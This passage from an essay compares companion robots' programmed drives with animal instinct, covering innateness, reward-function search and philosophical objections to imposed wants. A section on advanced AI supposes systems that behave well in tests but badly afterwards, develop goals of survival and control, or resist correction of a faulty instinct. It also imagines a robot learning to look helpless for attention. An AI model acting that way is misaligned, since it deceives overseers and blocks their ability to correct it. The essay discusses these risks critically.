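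Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company that makes the Familiar, told Banino that the robot will notice when someone has been sitting disengaged for a long time and come over to invite them to get up or play. If the robot also approaches because of its own internal state, its owner will have to work out whether it is responding to that or to her. Renfrew also says that the company has no business model that profits from the time people spend with the robot. If that is true, the company has less reason to reward the robot for getting attention. What the robot learns will still depend on its reward function, and independent researchers can't test its behaviour in people's homes until it goes on sale.

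### The charge of deception

Some critics object to such robots even if every display matches a drive. In the early 2000s, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people benefit from robot pets mainly by imagining, at some level, that the robot is a creature with feelings for them. That belief is false, and Sparrow thinks we have a duty to see the world as it is. He concludes that owners who enjoy the illusion fail slightly in that duty, and that companies that design for it are doing something wrong.

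Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, is more concerned about the effects of the caretaker loop. People become attached to what they look after, so a robot that asks for care is especially good at winning their affection. They may then start to feel that it cares about them too. Turkle worries that they will accept a performance of companionship in place of a relationship with someone who understands them.

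The usual reply is that owners know their robot is a machine. A person can cry at a film without believing that anyone has died, and the Nicobo owner who called hers "like a third child" didn't believe it was a child. This answers the charge of false belief for most adults, though not for small children or people with dementia. It doesn't fully answer Turkle, because people can know that something is a machine and still respond to it emotionally. Some of the women who scolded Kismet felt guilty even though they knew it was a robot.

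Defenders can also say that some of the benefits don't depend on an illusion. A soft robot is pleasant to hold, and owners can make friends with each other, as Okada was delighted to see when about 150 Nicobo owners recently met at a Panasonic factory. Experiments are needed to find out whether robots generally make people less lonely, because a meeting of enthusiastic fans can't show that.

A third reply is that a robot with real drives need not deceive anyone about them. When the home robot looks at the door because its company level is low, the display is accurate. It would be deceptive only if the robot looked at the door without needing company, which an engineer can check. This reply works less well for a robot with a sad face, because most people will think the robot feels sad, not that a drive level has fallen below 50. A designer who wanted to avoid the charge of deception would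 choose the plainer display. But that display might bring the robot fewer visits, and a manufacturer that sells robots for people to love has a reason to prefer the sad face.

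## How programmed drives compare with animal instinct

A sad-faced robot attracts help partly because it looks like an unhappy child, and adults don't have to learn from scratch how to respond to an unhappy child. People usually call such responses instinctive, and would probably call the child's crying instinctive too. By contrast, an engineer gave the robot its drive and could have left it out. How much this difference matters depends on what an instinct is, which biologists have disputed since at least the 1930s.

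### From fixed patterns to a disputed word

Konrad Lorenz thought of instincts as rigid movements, now usually called fixed action patterns. The standard example is a greylag goose whose egg has rolled out of the nest. She reaches over it with her bill and pulls it back. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she finishes the movement without it. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he believed that such patterns do not become more flexible with experience, and that flexible behaviour does not evolve from them. Most of his contemporaries assumed the opposite on both points.

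A simple robot fits Lorenz's description better than many animals do. If the home robot docks by reversing for three seconds, it will still reverse for three seconds when someone has moved the dock, even after a thousand failures.

In a 1953 critique of Lorenz, Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist who studied doves, objected that researchers who call a behaviour "innate" say how it did not develop without explaining how it did. Researchers often raised an animal in isolation and, if it still behaved normally, declared the behaviour innate. Lehrman pointed out that this experiment rules out only the experiences it removes. A spider that grows up alone and builds a normal web did not copy other spiders, but it may still have needed something else in its surroundings.

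Gilbert Gottlieb later studied ducklings, which normally prefer their own species' maternal call even if they have never heard it. When he prevented them from hearing their own peeping inside the egg, an experience few people would have thought relevant, they no longer reliably preferred the duck call to a chicken's.

In 1954 American psychologists travelled to Paris to discuss instinct with European ethologists, who had not expected to have to defend the concept. Many ethologists came to treat innate and learned behaviour as two ends of a scale, but Lorenz never gave up the sharp division between them.

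The word "innate" covers several properties that often occur together but need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* discusses four proposed definitions, all of which have shortcomings. A trait might count as innate if genes encode it, if it develops the same way in different environments, if its development resists disturbance, or if it is a psychological disposition that the environment merely triggers. *Innateness* cites the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who links the word to different clusters of ideas in different fields. It adds that psychologists contrast "innate" with "learned", while biologists contrast it with "acquired". These opposites differ because something can be acquired without being learned, such as a scratch, or French if a pill could provide it.

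These properties are easier to separate in robots than in animals. Suppose the maker of the home robot trains one robot in simulation, where it falls down stairs thousands of times, and then copies the resulting network into every robot sold. Each customer's robot avoids stairs from its first day, even though the behaviour was originally learned. Six months later, the maker sends out an update that makes all the robots avoid balconies, which none of them learned to do or did at the start.

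Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, defend the word "innate" by treating innateness as a matter of degree. They call a biological trait innate to the degree that its causes lie within the organism at the organism's origin, and acquired to the degree that they lie outside it. If we apply this to robots and treat leaving the factory as the origin, avoiding stairs is largely innate and avoiding balconies is acquired. These answers are clear, but they don't help an owner who wants to know whether her robot could ever lose its fear of stairs.

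*The conceptual critique of innateness* (2018) considers dropping the word "innate" from science, partly because it combines distinct properties and partly because people who call a trait innate may stop asking how it develops. A more useful way to compare animals with robots is to ask what an individual has before an experience and what the experience changes.

### Instincts that prepare an animal to learn

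An instinct may specify very little. A newly hatched gosling follows the first conspicuous moving thing it meets and soon forms a lasting attachment to it, a process biologists call imprinting. The moving thing is normally the gosling's mother, but Lorenz had goslings that followed him instead. They had hatched with a tendency to follow, a limited period for learning, and perhaps a rough preference for some shapes and sounds, but no picture of their mother.

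An engineer could give the home robot something similar by programming it to attach itself to whichever voice it hears most in its first two days, without specifying whose. The robot could then attach itself to the wrong person, such as a visiting plumber, much as Lorenz's goslings imprinted on a human.

Fear of snakes seems to work in a related way. Blumberg jumps when he sees a coiled rope, and explains that an ethologist would say people have a releasing mechanism for snakes. Experiments on rhesus monkeys by the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook suggest that experience plays a larger part. Monkeys raised in a laboratory showed little fear of snakes until they watched other monkeys react with terror. But when the researchers edited videos so that a terrified monkey seemed to be reacting to flowers, monkeys that watched them did not become afraid of flowers.

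The monkeys were apparently predisposed to learn one fear more easily than another. This predisposition may not be specific to snakes, since any long, winding shape might be easier to associate with alarm. Rats have a similar bias: they readily connect sickness with a recent taste and a shock with a recent light or noise, but have difficulty connecting sickness with a light or noise, or a shock with a taste.

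A designer can write this kind of readiness as a learning rate that depends on what the robot is looking at. Suppose the home robot's owner shouts a warning whenever it nears something dangerous, and the robot counts each shout as a loss of 100. The designer sets the learning rate to 0.5 for drops in the floor and 0.05 for rugs. The robot's values for drops and rugs both start at zero, and each update moves a value towards −100 by its learning rate times the remaining gap.

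| Shouts heard | Value of a drop in the floor | Value of a rug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −5 |
| 2 | −75 | −9.8 |
| 3 | −87.5 | −14.3 |

One shout makes the robot wary of stairs it has never fallen down, while a few careless shouts do little to make it afraid of rugs. The designer still has to supply a detector for drops and set a higher learning rate for them in advance. Natural selection presumably did the equivalent work for monkeys' fear of snakes.

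Blumberg's virtual hamster had a small amount of prepared learning. It foraged in a pen whose floor turned from grey to green, yellow and finally red, and on red it received a simulated shock until it left the area. It had two built-in responses to shock, freezing and running away, and chose between them at random. It also had a built-in association between shocks and its surroundings, so it did not have to work out where to look for a cause. Over 20 shocks it learned that running ended the pain sooner, and it began to run as soon as the floor turned green.

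Curiosity leaves even more to be learned from experience. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence that animals don't explore only because exploring has led to food. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. Exploring also stays rewarding when it leads to nothing else, whereas a learned reward fades unless it keeps leading to the original one. If company stopped coming, the doorway where the home robot waits would stop being rewarding, but the robot's drive for novelty would persist.

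### Where drives and instincts differ

| | Animal instinct | Programmed drive |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Selection among many generations of ancestors | A designer's choice, usually revised after tests |
| What is specified | Often sensitivities, rough detectors and a readiness to learn | Variables, ranges, weights and a reward rule, all written down |
| Room for learning | Varies with the behaviour, and normal development may depend on experience | As much or as little as the designer allows |
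| Dependence on a body that can die | Failure can kill the animal or leave it without young | Usually slight, though a drive may track a real battery |
| Interaction among drives | Through a shared physiology, with many side effects | Mostly through weights and rules that the designer chose |
| Signals | Many evolved together with the responses of their receivers | Usually borrowed from signals that people already respond to |

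Dogs get hungry because ancestors that ate in time left more puppies, and nobody had to understand hunger for this to happen. An engineer, however, can give a machine a drive for a purpose unrelated to the need it imitates. Blumberg describes Lucky, a virtual dog in an interactive story, whose need to urinate can depend on the plot instead of a bladder. If the viewer keeps ignoring the dog, a program that directs the story raises Lucky's variable for needing to urinate and alters the releasing mechanism so that the viewer's leg counts as a tree.

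Programmed drives are also more literal than the animal drives they are modelled on. Blumberg stresses that "hunger" and "releasing mechanism" are abstractions that help ethologists make sense of what an animal does. A programmer can point to the line of code where hunger enters a virtual dog's system, but nobody can point to one such place in a real dog's brain. The ethologist's model leaves out most of what is in a real dog, though it may cover nearly everything there is to a programmed dog's drives.

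Programmed drives simplify animal drives most in how they affect each other. Blumberg reports the ethologist David McFarland's objection that hunger is not a single variable, because an animal short of salt may behave differently from one short of thiamine, a vitamin. Drinking reduces thirst but also changes body temperature. The home robot's drives for charge and company affect each other in fewer ways. They compete for control, and a trip to see someone uses power. The robot is therefore easier to read in principle, since an observer has fewer combinations to consider, but its behaviour may seem limited to anyone used to living with a dog.

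Errors in an animal's drives also have more serious consequences. If the home robot misjudges its battery, it stops in the hall until someone carries it to the dock. It is no worse off afterwards, and its design stays the same unless the maker learns of the fault and corrects it. The maker could do that for every robot overnight. An animal that misjudges its hunger badly enough dies, and any inherited tendency behind the mistake becomes slightly rarer. Selection therefore corrects faults in animal drives without anyone having to notice them, but very slowly and only if they affect survival or reproduction.

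Programmed drives and animal instincts have different histories, and signals show this most clearly. In birds, begging and the parents' response to it evolved together, whereas a robot's designer copied its sad face from a relationship in which responding to that expression was usually worthwhile.

Something like selection acts on robots once companies sell them. Models whose displays people enjoy responding to will sell better, and their makers will copy those displays in the next model. But this favours displays that attract people, whether or not they match a drive, and a buyer who can't see the robot's variables can't reward accuracy.

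### Robots modelled on dogs

Some designers have tried to reduce these differences by copying drives from ethology in detail. Blumberg's most ambitious creature was Silas, a virtual dog that reacted to the gestures of people standing in front of a screen. The software had 90 behaviours, 28 motivational variables and 86 releasing mechanisms, in an arrangement taken from Tinbergen, Lorenz, McFarland and Ludlow. In an experiment on learning, a puppet trained Silas to sit in response to an outstretched hand by giving him a bone, and the value of that combination levelled off after about 20 trials. As real animals often do, Silas attached little value to a second gesture that was later added at exactly the same moment as the first, because it predicted nothing new.

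Blumberg writes that people knew when Silas was happy or sad, and why. His evidence is that in hundreds of demonstrations, visitors rarely asked why the dog had done something. But a visitor who was confidently wrong would not have asked either. Blumberg himself sometimes had to guess. When the actor Alan Alda scolded Silas for shaking a hamster, the dog dropped it and moved off looking contrite, then growled at the hamster on the way past. Blumberg writes that "presumably" Silas's aggression had risen because he was so close to the hamster, which a log of the variables would have confirmed or ruled out.

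Sony's robot dog AIBO applied the approach in a physical robot. *Ethological Modeling and Architecture for an Entertainment Robot*, by Arkin, Fujita and colleagues, draws on the literature to divide canine behaviour into twelve main classes. Ten came from a catalogue by the biologist J. P. Scott, and the team added two for the implementation. The classes include investigating, eating and drinking, seeking shelter, conflict, excretion, and soliciting care.

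The list is a good guide to what a robot should do to seem doglike, but it doesn't describe what makes a dog do those things. Excretion is the clearest example, since it rids a dog of waste but a robot could only act it out. Soliciting care, however, is useful to a robot that needs someone to put it on its charger. A designer using such a list could ask whether each behaviour would meet a need the robot has. If it wouldn't, an observer who interprets the behaviour as they would a dog's will infer a need that the robot doesn't have.

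Blumberg acknowledged this limit. He cared about how his creatures behaved over time, not whether their software resembled a brain. That may be enough for a companion or a cartoon, but copying an animal's behaviour doesn't explain why the animal has those particular drives.

### Finding a reward function by search

Animals inherited their rewards from ancestors that survived, and researchers can imitate this by letting a program discover which rewards help an agent do well. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether organisms could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Each simulated organism inherited a network that judged situations as better or worse, and it used those judgements to adjust its behaviour. The network's judgements changed only over generations. Populations that both evolved and learned were more successful at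 surviving to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. *Learning and evolution* describes the general idea as evolution turning sensory information into reinforcement signals that the organism generates for itself.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied the question in a simulated grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations vary from one simulated lifetime to the next.

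Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, but at each later step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. It cannot eat while thirsty. If the food is five moves from the water and every move succeeds, an agent that has just drunk has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of still being able to eat when it arrives.

The researchers gave the agent one point of fitness for every step without hunger and none for water. They then looked for the reward function that led to the highest fitness:

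1. They listed 3,240 reward functions. Each one assigned a reward between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.
2. They gave one of these functions to an agent that knew nothing about where the food and water were.
3. The agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned which actions brought the most reward, by a method much like the one that taught the home robot to wait in the doorway.
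4. They added up the agent's fitness, which the agent itself never received as a signal.
5. They repeated this with food and water in different corners and with different learning settings, took the average fitness under the best setting, and went on to the next reward function.

The obvious choice would be to reward the agent for fitness itself, with a positive number for being fed and zero for everything else. Agents with that reward did very badly. Those that could also receive a negative reward whenever they were hungry did better, but many functions that took account of thirst beat them. This was the best one:

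| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The difference between the first two lines is a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry. The researchers leave the other two lines out of this calculation because the agent is so rarely fed. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. With some other reward functions, agents stayed free of thirst far more of the time but ate too little.

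The penalty probably helps because the agent's reward improves immediately, from the very first drink. Without the penalty, the agent has to discover that drinking is sometimes followed by a successful meal, and the value of the food has to spread back to drinking one step at a time.

The search was not programmed to value water, but it found a reward that works like thirst because water was useful in every version of the world. The water's location changed between lifetimes, so no fixed reward could include it, and each agent had to learn the route. The home robot has a similar division between what is built in and what is learned. It starts with a need for company and learns which door people use. In the search, though, the division reflects what stayed the same between lifetimes and what changed, not just the designer's convenience.

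In another experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box than for a closed one, with a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents therefore spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they were ready when food appeared. They then ran back and forth between two boxes, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed by one and waited for it to close.

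Psychologists would call the early behaviour play. It doesn't meet Scheunemann and colleagues' criterion for intrinsic motivation, because the reward depends on a particular signal representing boxes. Singh and colleagues draw no firm line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. In their view, rewarded behaviour ranges from contributing directly to fitness to contributing only indirectly.

This approach gives a drive a purpose beyond the designer's taste, but it still depends on the designer's choices. Singh and colleagues chose what counted as fitness and which conditions a reward could depend on. If they had left thirst off the list, the search could not have produced a penalty for it. They also tried every option in turn rather than simulating evolution. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* instead evolved reward functions in the same world of food and water. It suggests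 that such searches may be most useful when environments differ or change over time, or when an agent's life is short.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation closer to nature. Agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it as they hunt for food in a simulated physical world. An agent's age and energy determine whether it reproduces or dies, and no central program ranks the agents. The population can therefore grow or shrink, and rewards that help it grow should spread. The researchers still wrote the rules for birth and death, and a simulated death harms nobody, but the drives at least depend on whether the agent stays alive.

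For a home robot, the obvious measure of fitness would be how long owners keep using it. A search with that goal might produce a drive to stay charged, but it might equally produce a reward for being picked up, which would lead the robot to look helpless whenever someone passed. Drives found this way would also be harder to explain. An engineer who writes a drive usually knows what it is for, but one who finds it by search has to work that out from the robot's behaviour, as a biologist does with an animal.

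### Instincts for advanced AI

Several researchers have proposed giving far more capable machines something like instincts, in the hope that built-in drives will keep them safe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has designed an architecture around a cost module, which measures how bad the agent's situation is. One part, the intrinsic cost, can't be changed by learning. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent uses a model of the world to imagine the results of different actions and chooses those with the lowest expected cost. In the home robot, the total drive would be the intrinsic cost, and the learned values would serve as the critic.

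Keeping the cost fixed stops an agent from unlearning a drive, but the drive can still be wrong, as with the robot that blocked the kitchen doorway, whose reward function was also fixed. An engineer can write a cost for a low battery because the battery has a gauge, but no gauge exists for whether people nearby are well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised LeCun's proposal for relying on built-in drives that would make a machine care about people without explaining how to write them. LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that engineers will refine the safeguards through testing, as they did with jet engines. That is plausible for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but less reassuring for a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

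Byrnes looks for the missing drives in the brain. He divides the brain into a large part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a smaller part that genes largely specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The smaller part steers the larger one by sending it rewards and other signals.

Byrnes tries to explain how a fixed circuit can reward something like a friend's happiness when the concept of a friend exists only in the part of the brain that learns. He proposes that the circuit has crude built-in detectors, perhaps for faces or slithering movement. The learning part comes to predict when these detectors will respond, so eventually the thought of a snake can set off the same reaction as a real one. A child who learns the word "snake" would therefore not need a separate instinct to react to it.

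The division is open to dispute. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that much animal behaviour depends on brain wiring that genes specify in advance, and that learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers tend to assume. If that applies to the human cortex, a machine that learned everything from a few steering signals would be a poor copy of it. A more immediate problem is that nobody knows which circuits produce human kindness or what signals they send, and Byrnes treats this as an open research question. The answer might also be unwelcome, because human social drives produce envy and revenge as well as kindness, and it isn't clear whether either kind of drive would work without the other.

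Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal of this kind at the Ai4 conference in 2025. He argued that keeping AI submissive would fail once it became much cleverer than people, and that developers should give it maternal instincts. According to madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, he expects intelligent systems to develop goals of staying alive and gaining control. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admitted that it was not clear how to build such instincts into AI.

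Hinton has since repeated the idea, calling it "the best I can do here, so far" at a conference in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. The same article mentions the researcher Tim Dettmers, who doubts that superintelligence is coming because he expects computing to run into physical limits. If he is right, the instinct may be unnecessary, but that doesn't tell us whether it would work. Hinton made the comparison again at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that the proposal remains theoretical and that nobody has established a reliable method for making such systems put human safety first.

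The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby is weak on this point, because a baby influences its mother but has no general control over her. She takes scissors away from it however loudly it cries. A machine that cared for adults in this way might protect them very well while ignoring what they wanted.

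Maternal care in animals also shows how much Hinton's phrase leaves unspecified. Giving birth prepares a ewe to learn her newborn's smell within a few hours, and she then usually drives other lambs away. Shepherds exploit this by dressing an orphan in the skin of a ewe's dead lamb so that she will accept it. The instinct combines a trigger, a short learning period and a normally reliable cue, and a designer would need an equivalent of each. The designer would have to decide what event starts the attachment, how the machine recognises the people it should care about, and whether it can extend that care to people it has never met.

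Hinton suggests that a caring machine would not want to remove its maternal instinct, because it would not want people to die. This is reasonable, since an agent that judges a change by its present goals will normally reject one that works against them. But a machine with a faulty instinct would have just as much reason to resist correction, for example if it had attached itself to the wrong people or learned to value signs of human happiness instead of the happiness itself.

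## The objection that a machine's drives are imposed

If engineers ever built the maternal instinct that Hinton hopes for, the machine would care about people because someone had decided that it should. The home robot looks for company for the same reason. Many people would conclude that it doesn't really want company and is only carrying out its makers' wishes. Scheunemann and colleagues concede that the motivation they install is strictly extrinsic. Their reason is that true intrinsic motivation is often thought to require an agent that gives itself its own laws, which in robots is still only a theoretical idea. They describe using their models to let robots "pretend to be intrinsically motivated".

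A critic who calls a robot's drive imposed may mean that the drive has no meaning for the robot, that the robot has nothing at stake, that the want belongs to someone else, or that installing it was wrong. These objections rest on different premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Borrowed meaning

The marks on a page mean something only because people read them that way. Some philosophers think that the same is true of everything inside a computer. For the home robot, the argument goes like this:

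1. The company drive is a number that a program raises and lowers by rules, and the rules would work in the same way whatever the number stood for.
2. Following rules of this kind can't give the number a meaning.
3. The number is therefore about company only because the robot's makers and users treat it that way.
4. To want company, the robot would need a state that is about company without their help.
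5. So the robot does not want company.

Searle (1980) gives the best-known defence of the second premise in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagines himself in a locked room, matching Chinese symbols with one another by following English instructions. He gets so good at it that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He then puts the room inside a robot. Some of the symbols now come from a television camera and others move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and still only matches shapes. Searle concludes that any meaning a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. John Haugeland called such meaning derivative, in contrast to the original meaning of people's own thoughts.

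Searle's thought experiment applies equally to a robot that learns. The man in the room could keep a ledger of values and correct them using the prediction-error rule. When the home robot heard keys in the door, he would cross out 10 and write 10.64 without knowing that the entry had anything to do with keys.

Many philosophers find promising the reply that a state can get its meaning from its history, without anyone assigning it. Ruth Millikan's account of biological function starts from cases like the heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping by earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist today. A state in an animal's brain can have the function of tracking food for the same kind of reason, and it can then be wrong, as when a frog snaps at a pellet that isn't food.

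Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state a job within one lifetime. Suppose a state in the home robot responds to the sound of keys, and learning gives that state control over the wheels because the sound has usually come before company. The state now has the job of signalling that someone is home. No engineer gave it that job, and the engineers may not know that this family uses keys.

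The reply works better for learned values than for drives. The drive for company has its role because a designer intended it to, which is what the critic means by borrowed meaning. Dretske's version also has an awkward consequence for copies, because he tied this kind of meaning to the individual's own learning. If the maker trains one robot to avoid stairs and copies its network into all the others, only the first has learned anything, so Dretske would have to treat the copies differently. He took a similar line on purely instinctive behaviour in animals, so anyone who uses his account against a copied robot should be ready to say the same about a newly hatched spider. On Millikan's view, the copies could inherit the function, since the maker reproduced the network for what it did.

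Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, propose an account of error that does not depend on evolutionary selection. An agent errs, on their account, when coordination breaks down among its own goals and its ways of perceiving and moving. Their main example is an infant who keeps reaching for a toy in its old hiding place after watching someone hide it in a new one. The home robot might err in a similar way when it reverses towards a dock that is no longer there, if its next movements depend on making contact. The mistake would then be visible in the robot's own activity, without comparing it with the designer's plans.

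None of this makes the man in the room understand Chinese, so Searle would say it misses the point. His opponents answer that the whole system understands, not the man. He replies that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but having a drive requires less than understanding a language. A hungry dog only has to be in a state that is about food and can be mistaken about it, without understanding the word "food". The accounts based on function at least explain how a state could be about something and be mistaken.

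Searle's argument also has little to do with imposition. He allows that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but holds that running a program is never enough by itself. He would say the same of a program that came together by accident. If he is right, the trouble with the company drive is that it exists only as a program, whether or not an engineer chose it.

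### Nothing to lose

Haugeland also complained that computers don't give a damn. A robot might have states that are about its battery and still have no reason to mind whether the battery is full:

1. Things can matter to a system only if it has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
2. The home robot exists whether or not it does anything.
3. So nothing matters to the home robot, including how much company it has.
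4. A drive that serves nothing that matters to the robot can serve only the people who made it.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Froese and Ziemke (2009) develop it for robotics in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which traces the mind back to the way living things maintain themselves. Jonas considered a torpedo that steers towards its target. It has sensors and a motor, but he could find nothing in it that could have a purpose. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going because its existence consists of its activity. The home robot can spend a month switched off in a cupboard and still be the same robot, whereas a hamster whose body shut down for a month would be dead.

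Froese and Ziemke apply this to a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, that has one input for hunger and another for thirst. They accept that the inputs help to produce its behaviour, but say that talk of the robot's desire to drink is metaphorical at best and misleading at worst, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning. They make a similar point about an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. If an experimenter added a rule that it must stay on the left half, they argue, crossing the middle would matter to the experimenter but not to the robot.

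The same objection applies to the home robot's range for company. If an engineer changed it overnight from 50–80 to 10–40, the robot would spend most of the next day alone without looking for anyone, and no part of it would be worse off. The charge drive is different because it tracks a real battery.

A critic of this argument can therefore point to robots whose continued operation depends on what they do. The ethologist David McFarland studied such robots in McFarland and Spier (1997), *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*. Their basic cycle is to work, find fuel and refuel, and they must balance these activities so that they get work done without running too low to reach fuel. Ieropoulos similarly defines energetic autonomy as the ability to stay viable for long periods without falling so short of any vital resource that recovery is impossible. The home robot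 hardly meets this standard, because if it runs out of charge, anyone can carry it to the dock.

Engineers in Bristol have built robots that run on food. Melhuish (2006) describes EcoBot-II, which is powered by microbial fuel cells, where microbes produce electricity by breaking down organic matter. The team tried sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuel in bench experiments. In endurance tests the robot ran for 12 days, moving towards light, sensing temperature and sending a radio message about every 14 minutes. The tests showed that a robot can run on very little power, but EcoBot-II's tasks did not include finding its own food.

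*Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, 2010) examines how such a metabolism might shape motivation. A simulated robot had to manage two resources, and its controller evolved under the limits of an artificial metabolism. States resembling motivation emerged from the controller's dynamics. When the researchers altered the metabolic limits, the robot became worse at anticipating, even in some cases when the new limits were much less severe. This suggests that the robot's motivation fitted its particular energy supply and was not a general-purpose label attached to it. However, the metabolism was simulated, so the robot could run short only of simulated energy.

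In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from this objection, noting that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and asking whose goals these are. They propose that a machine should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself, and that soft materials could help. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, feelings in their account signal that something needs repair, so a machine with a sense of its own vulnerability should try to reduce threats to its existence.

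Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small version of the idea in software. They object that earlier "homeostatic" systems merely kept arbitrary values within a set range, a description that fits the home robot's company drive exactly. Their own system is a neural network that classifies images, such as handwritten digits, and whose ability to learn depends on what it classifies:

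1. The network looks at an image and guesses the digit.
2. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, it may "ingest" the digit. The digits 5 to 9 raise its learning rate by a small step, and the digits 0 to 4 lower it.
3. Before deciding, it simulates itself on recent images, once with the new learning rate and once with the old one.
4. It ingests the digit only if the new rate would have made it more accurate.

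To make the task harder, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every image of a 0 might suddenly be labelled 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was only slightly worse at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

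This is reasonable evidence that regulating its own learning helps a network cope with change, although the researchers did not compare it with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate. It is much weaker evidence that the network has anything to lose, because the researchers decided what each digit would do to it and chose accuracy as what it should protect. In their published pseudocode, the effect depends on the digit the network guesses, not the one in the image. If the full program works the same way, a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets the effect of an 8, whereas a person who mistakes bleach for milk and drinks it is still harmed by the bleach.

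Froese and Ziemke would not accept any of these machines as a full answer. They require an agent to produce and maintain itself, and to notice when it is heading towards the limits of survival and change its behaviour to avoid them. An ordinary homeostatic mechanism protects the variables it monitors but not itself. They think the first requirement rules out both direct design and artificial evolution, because both need someone outside to specify the agent. Engineers would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, which Froese and Ziemke call the hard problem of enactive AI.

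Some versions of the enactive view are less demanding. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might have an identity beyond that of the organism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, focus on a proposal to ground an artificial agent's values in stable, self-sustaining patterns of perceiving and moving. A robot could have such patterns without a metabolism. But a pattern can sustain itself without being good for the agent, as when the home robot keeps blocking the kitchen doorway. This approach would therefore need a further account of why the robot should care about its habits.

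The first premise of the argument is also open to doubt. A candle flame has to keep burning to exist, and nobody thinks that it minds going out. Enactivists can answer that a flame doesn't monitor itself or act to prevent its own end. But if monitoring is what matters, the critic needs to explain why it doesn't matter in a robot that lacks a precarious existence. *Living systems* argues that the special way organisms interact with their surroundings is not enough to justify enactivists' talk of purpose. Froese and Ziemke concede that their link between precarious existence and a meaningful point of view is not logically necessary.

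A self-sufficient robot's need for charge is more than a label, because the robot will run out of power if it fails to act. It needs charge in the sense that a plant needs water. Neither EcoBot-II nor the digit network could test whether this need matters to the robot.

### Wants that somebody else installed

A person has a great deal to lose and still may have wants that are not her own. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented academics, Ann, who works all the time because she values it, and Beth, who has a more relaxed life. Their dean wants more out of Beth, so he has her secretly brainwashed overnight with Ann's values. Beth wakes up eager to work and sees nothing wrong when she reflects on it. Most people feel that the eagerness is Ann's own but not Beth's, even though the two women are now alike in the relevant way. The case suggests an argument about robots:

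1. A want is not an agent's own if someone else installed it without going through the agent's judgement and the agent can't get rid of it.
2. Engineers installed the robot's drives in this way, and it can't get rid of them.
3. So the robot's drives are not its own.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required of a moral agent could fail to be one, because its engineered history would undermine its autonomy and therefore its responsibility. More sophisticated software would not solve this problem, since it would also be engineered.

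But genes and upbringing install wants too. Babies don't choose to enjoy sugar or fear falling, and most children absorb their parents' language and manners long before they can judge them. Another important difference between Beth and the home robot is that the brainwashers overrode values she already had, whereas the robot had no earlier wants.

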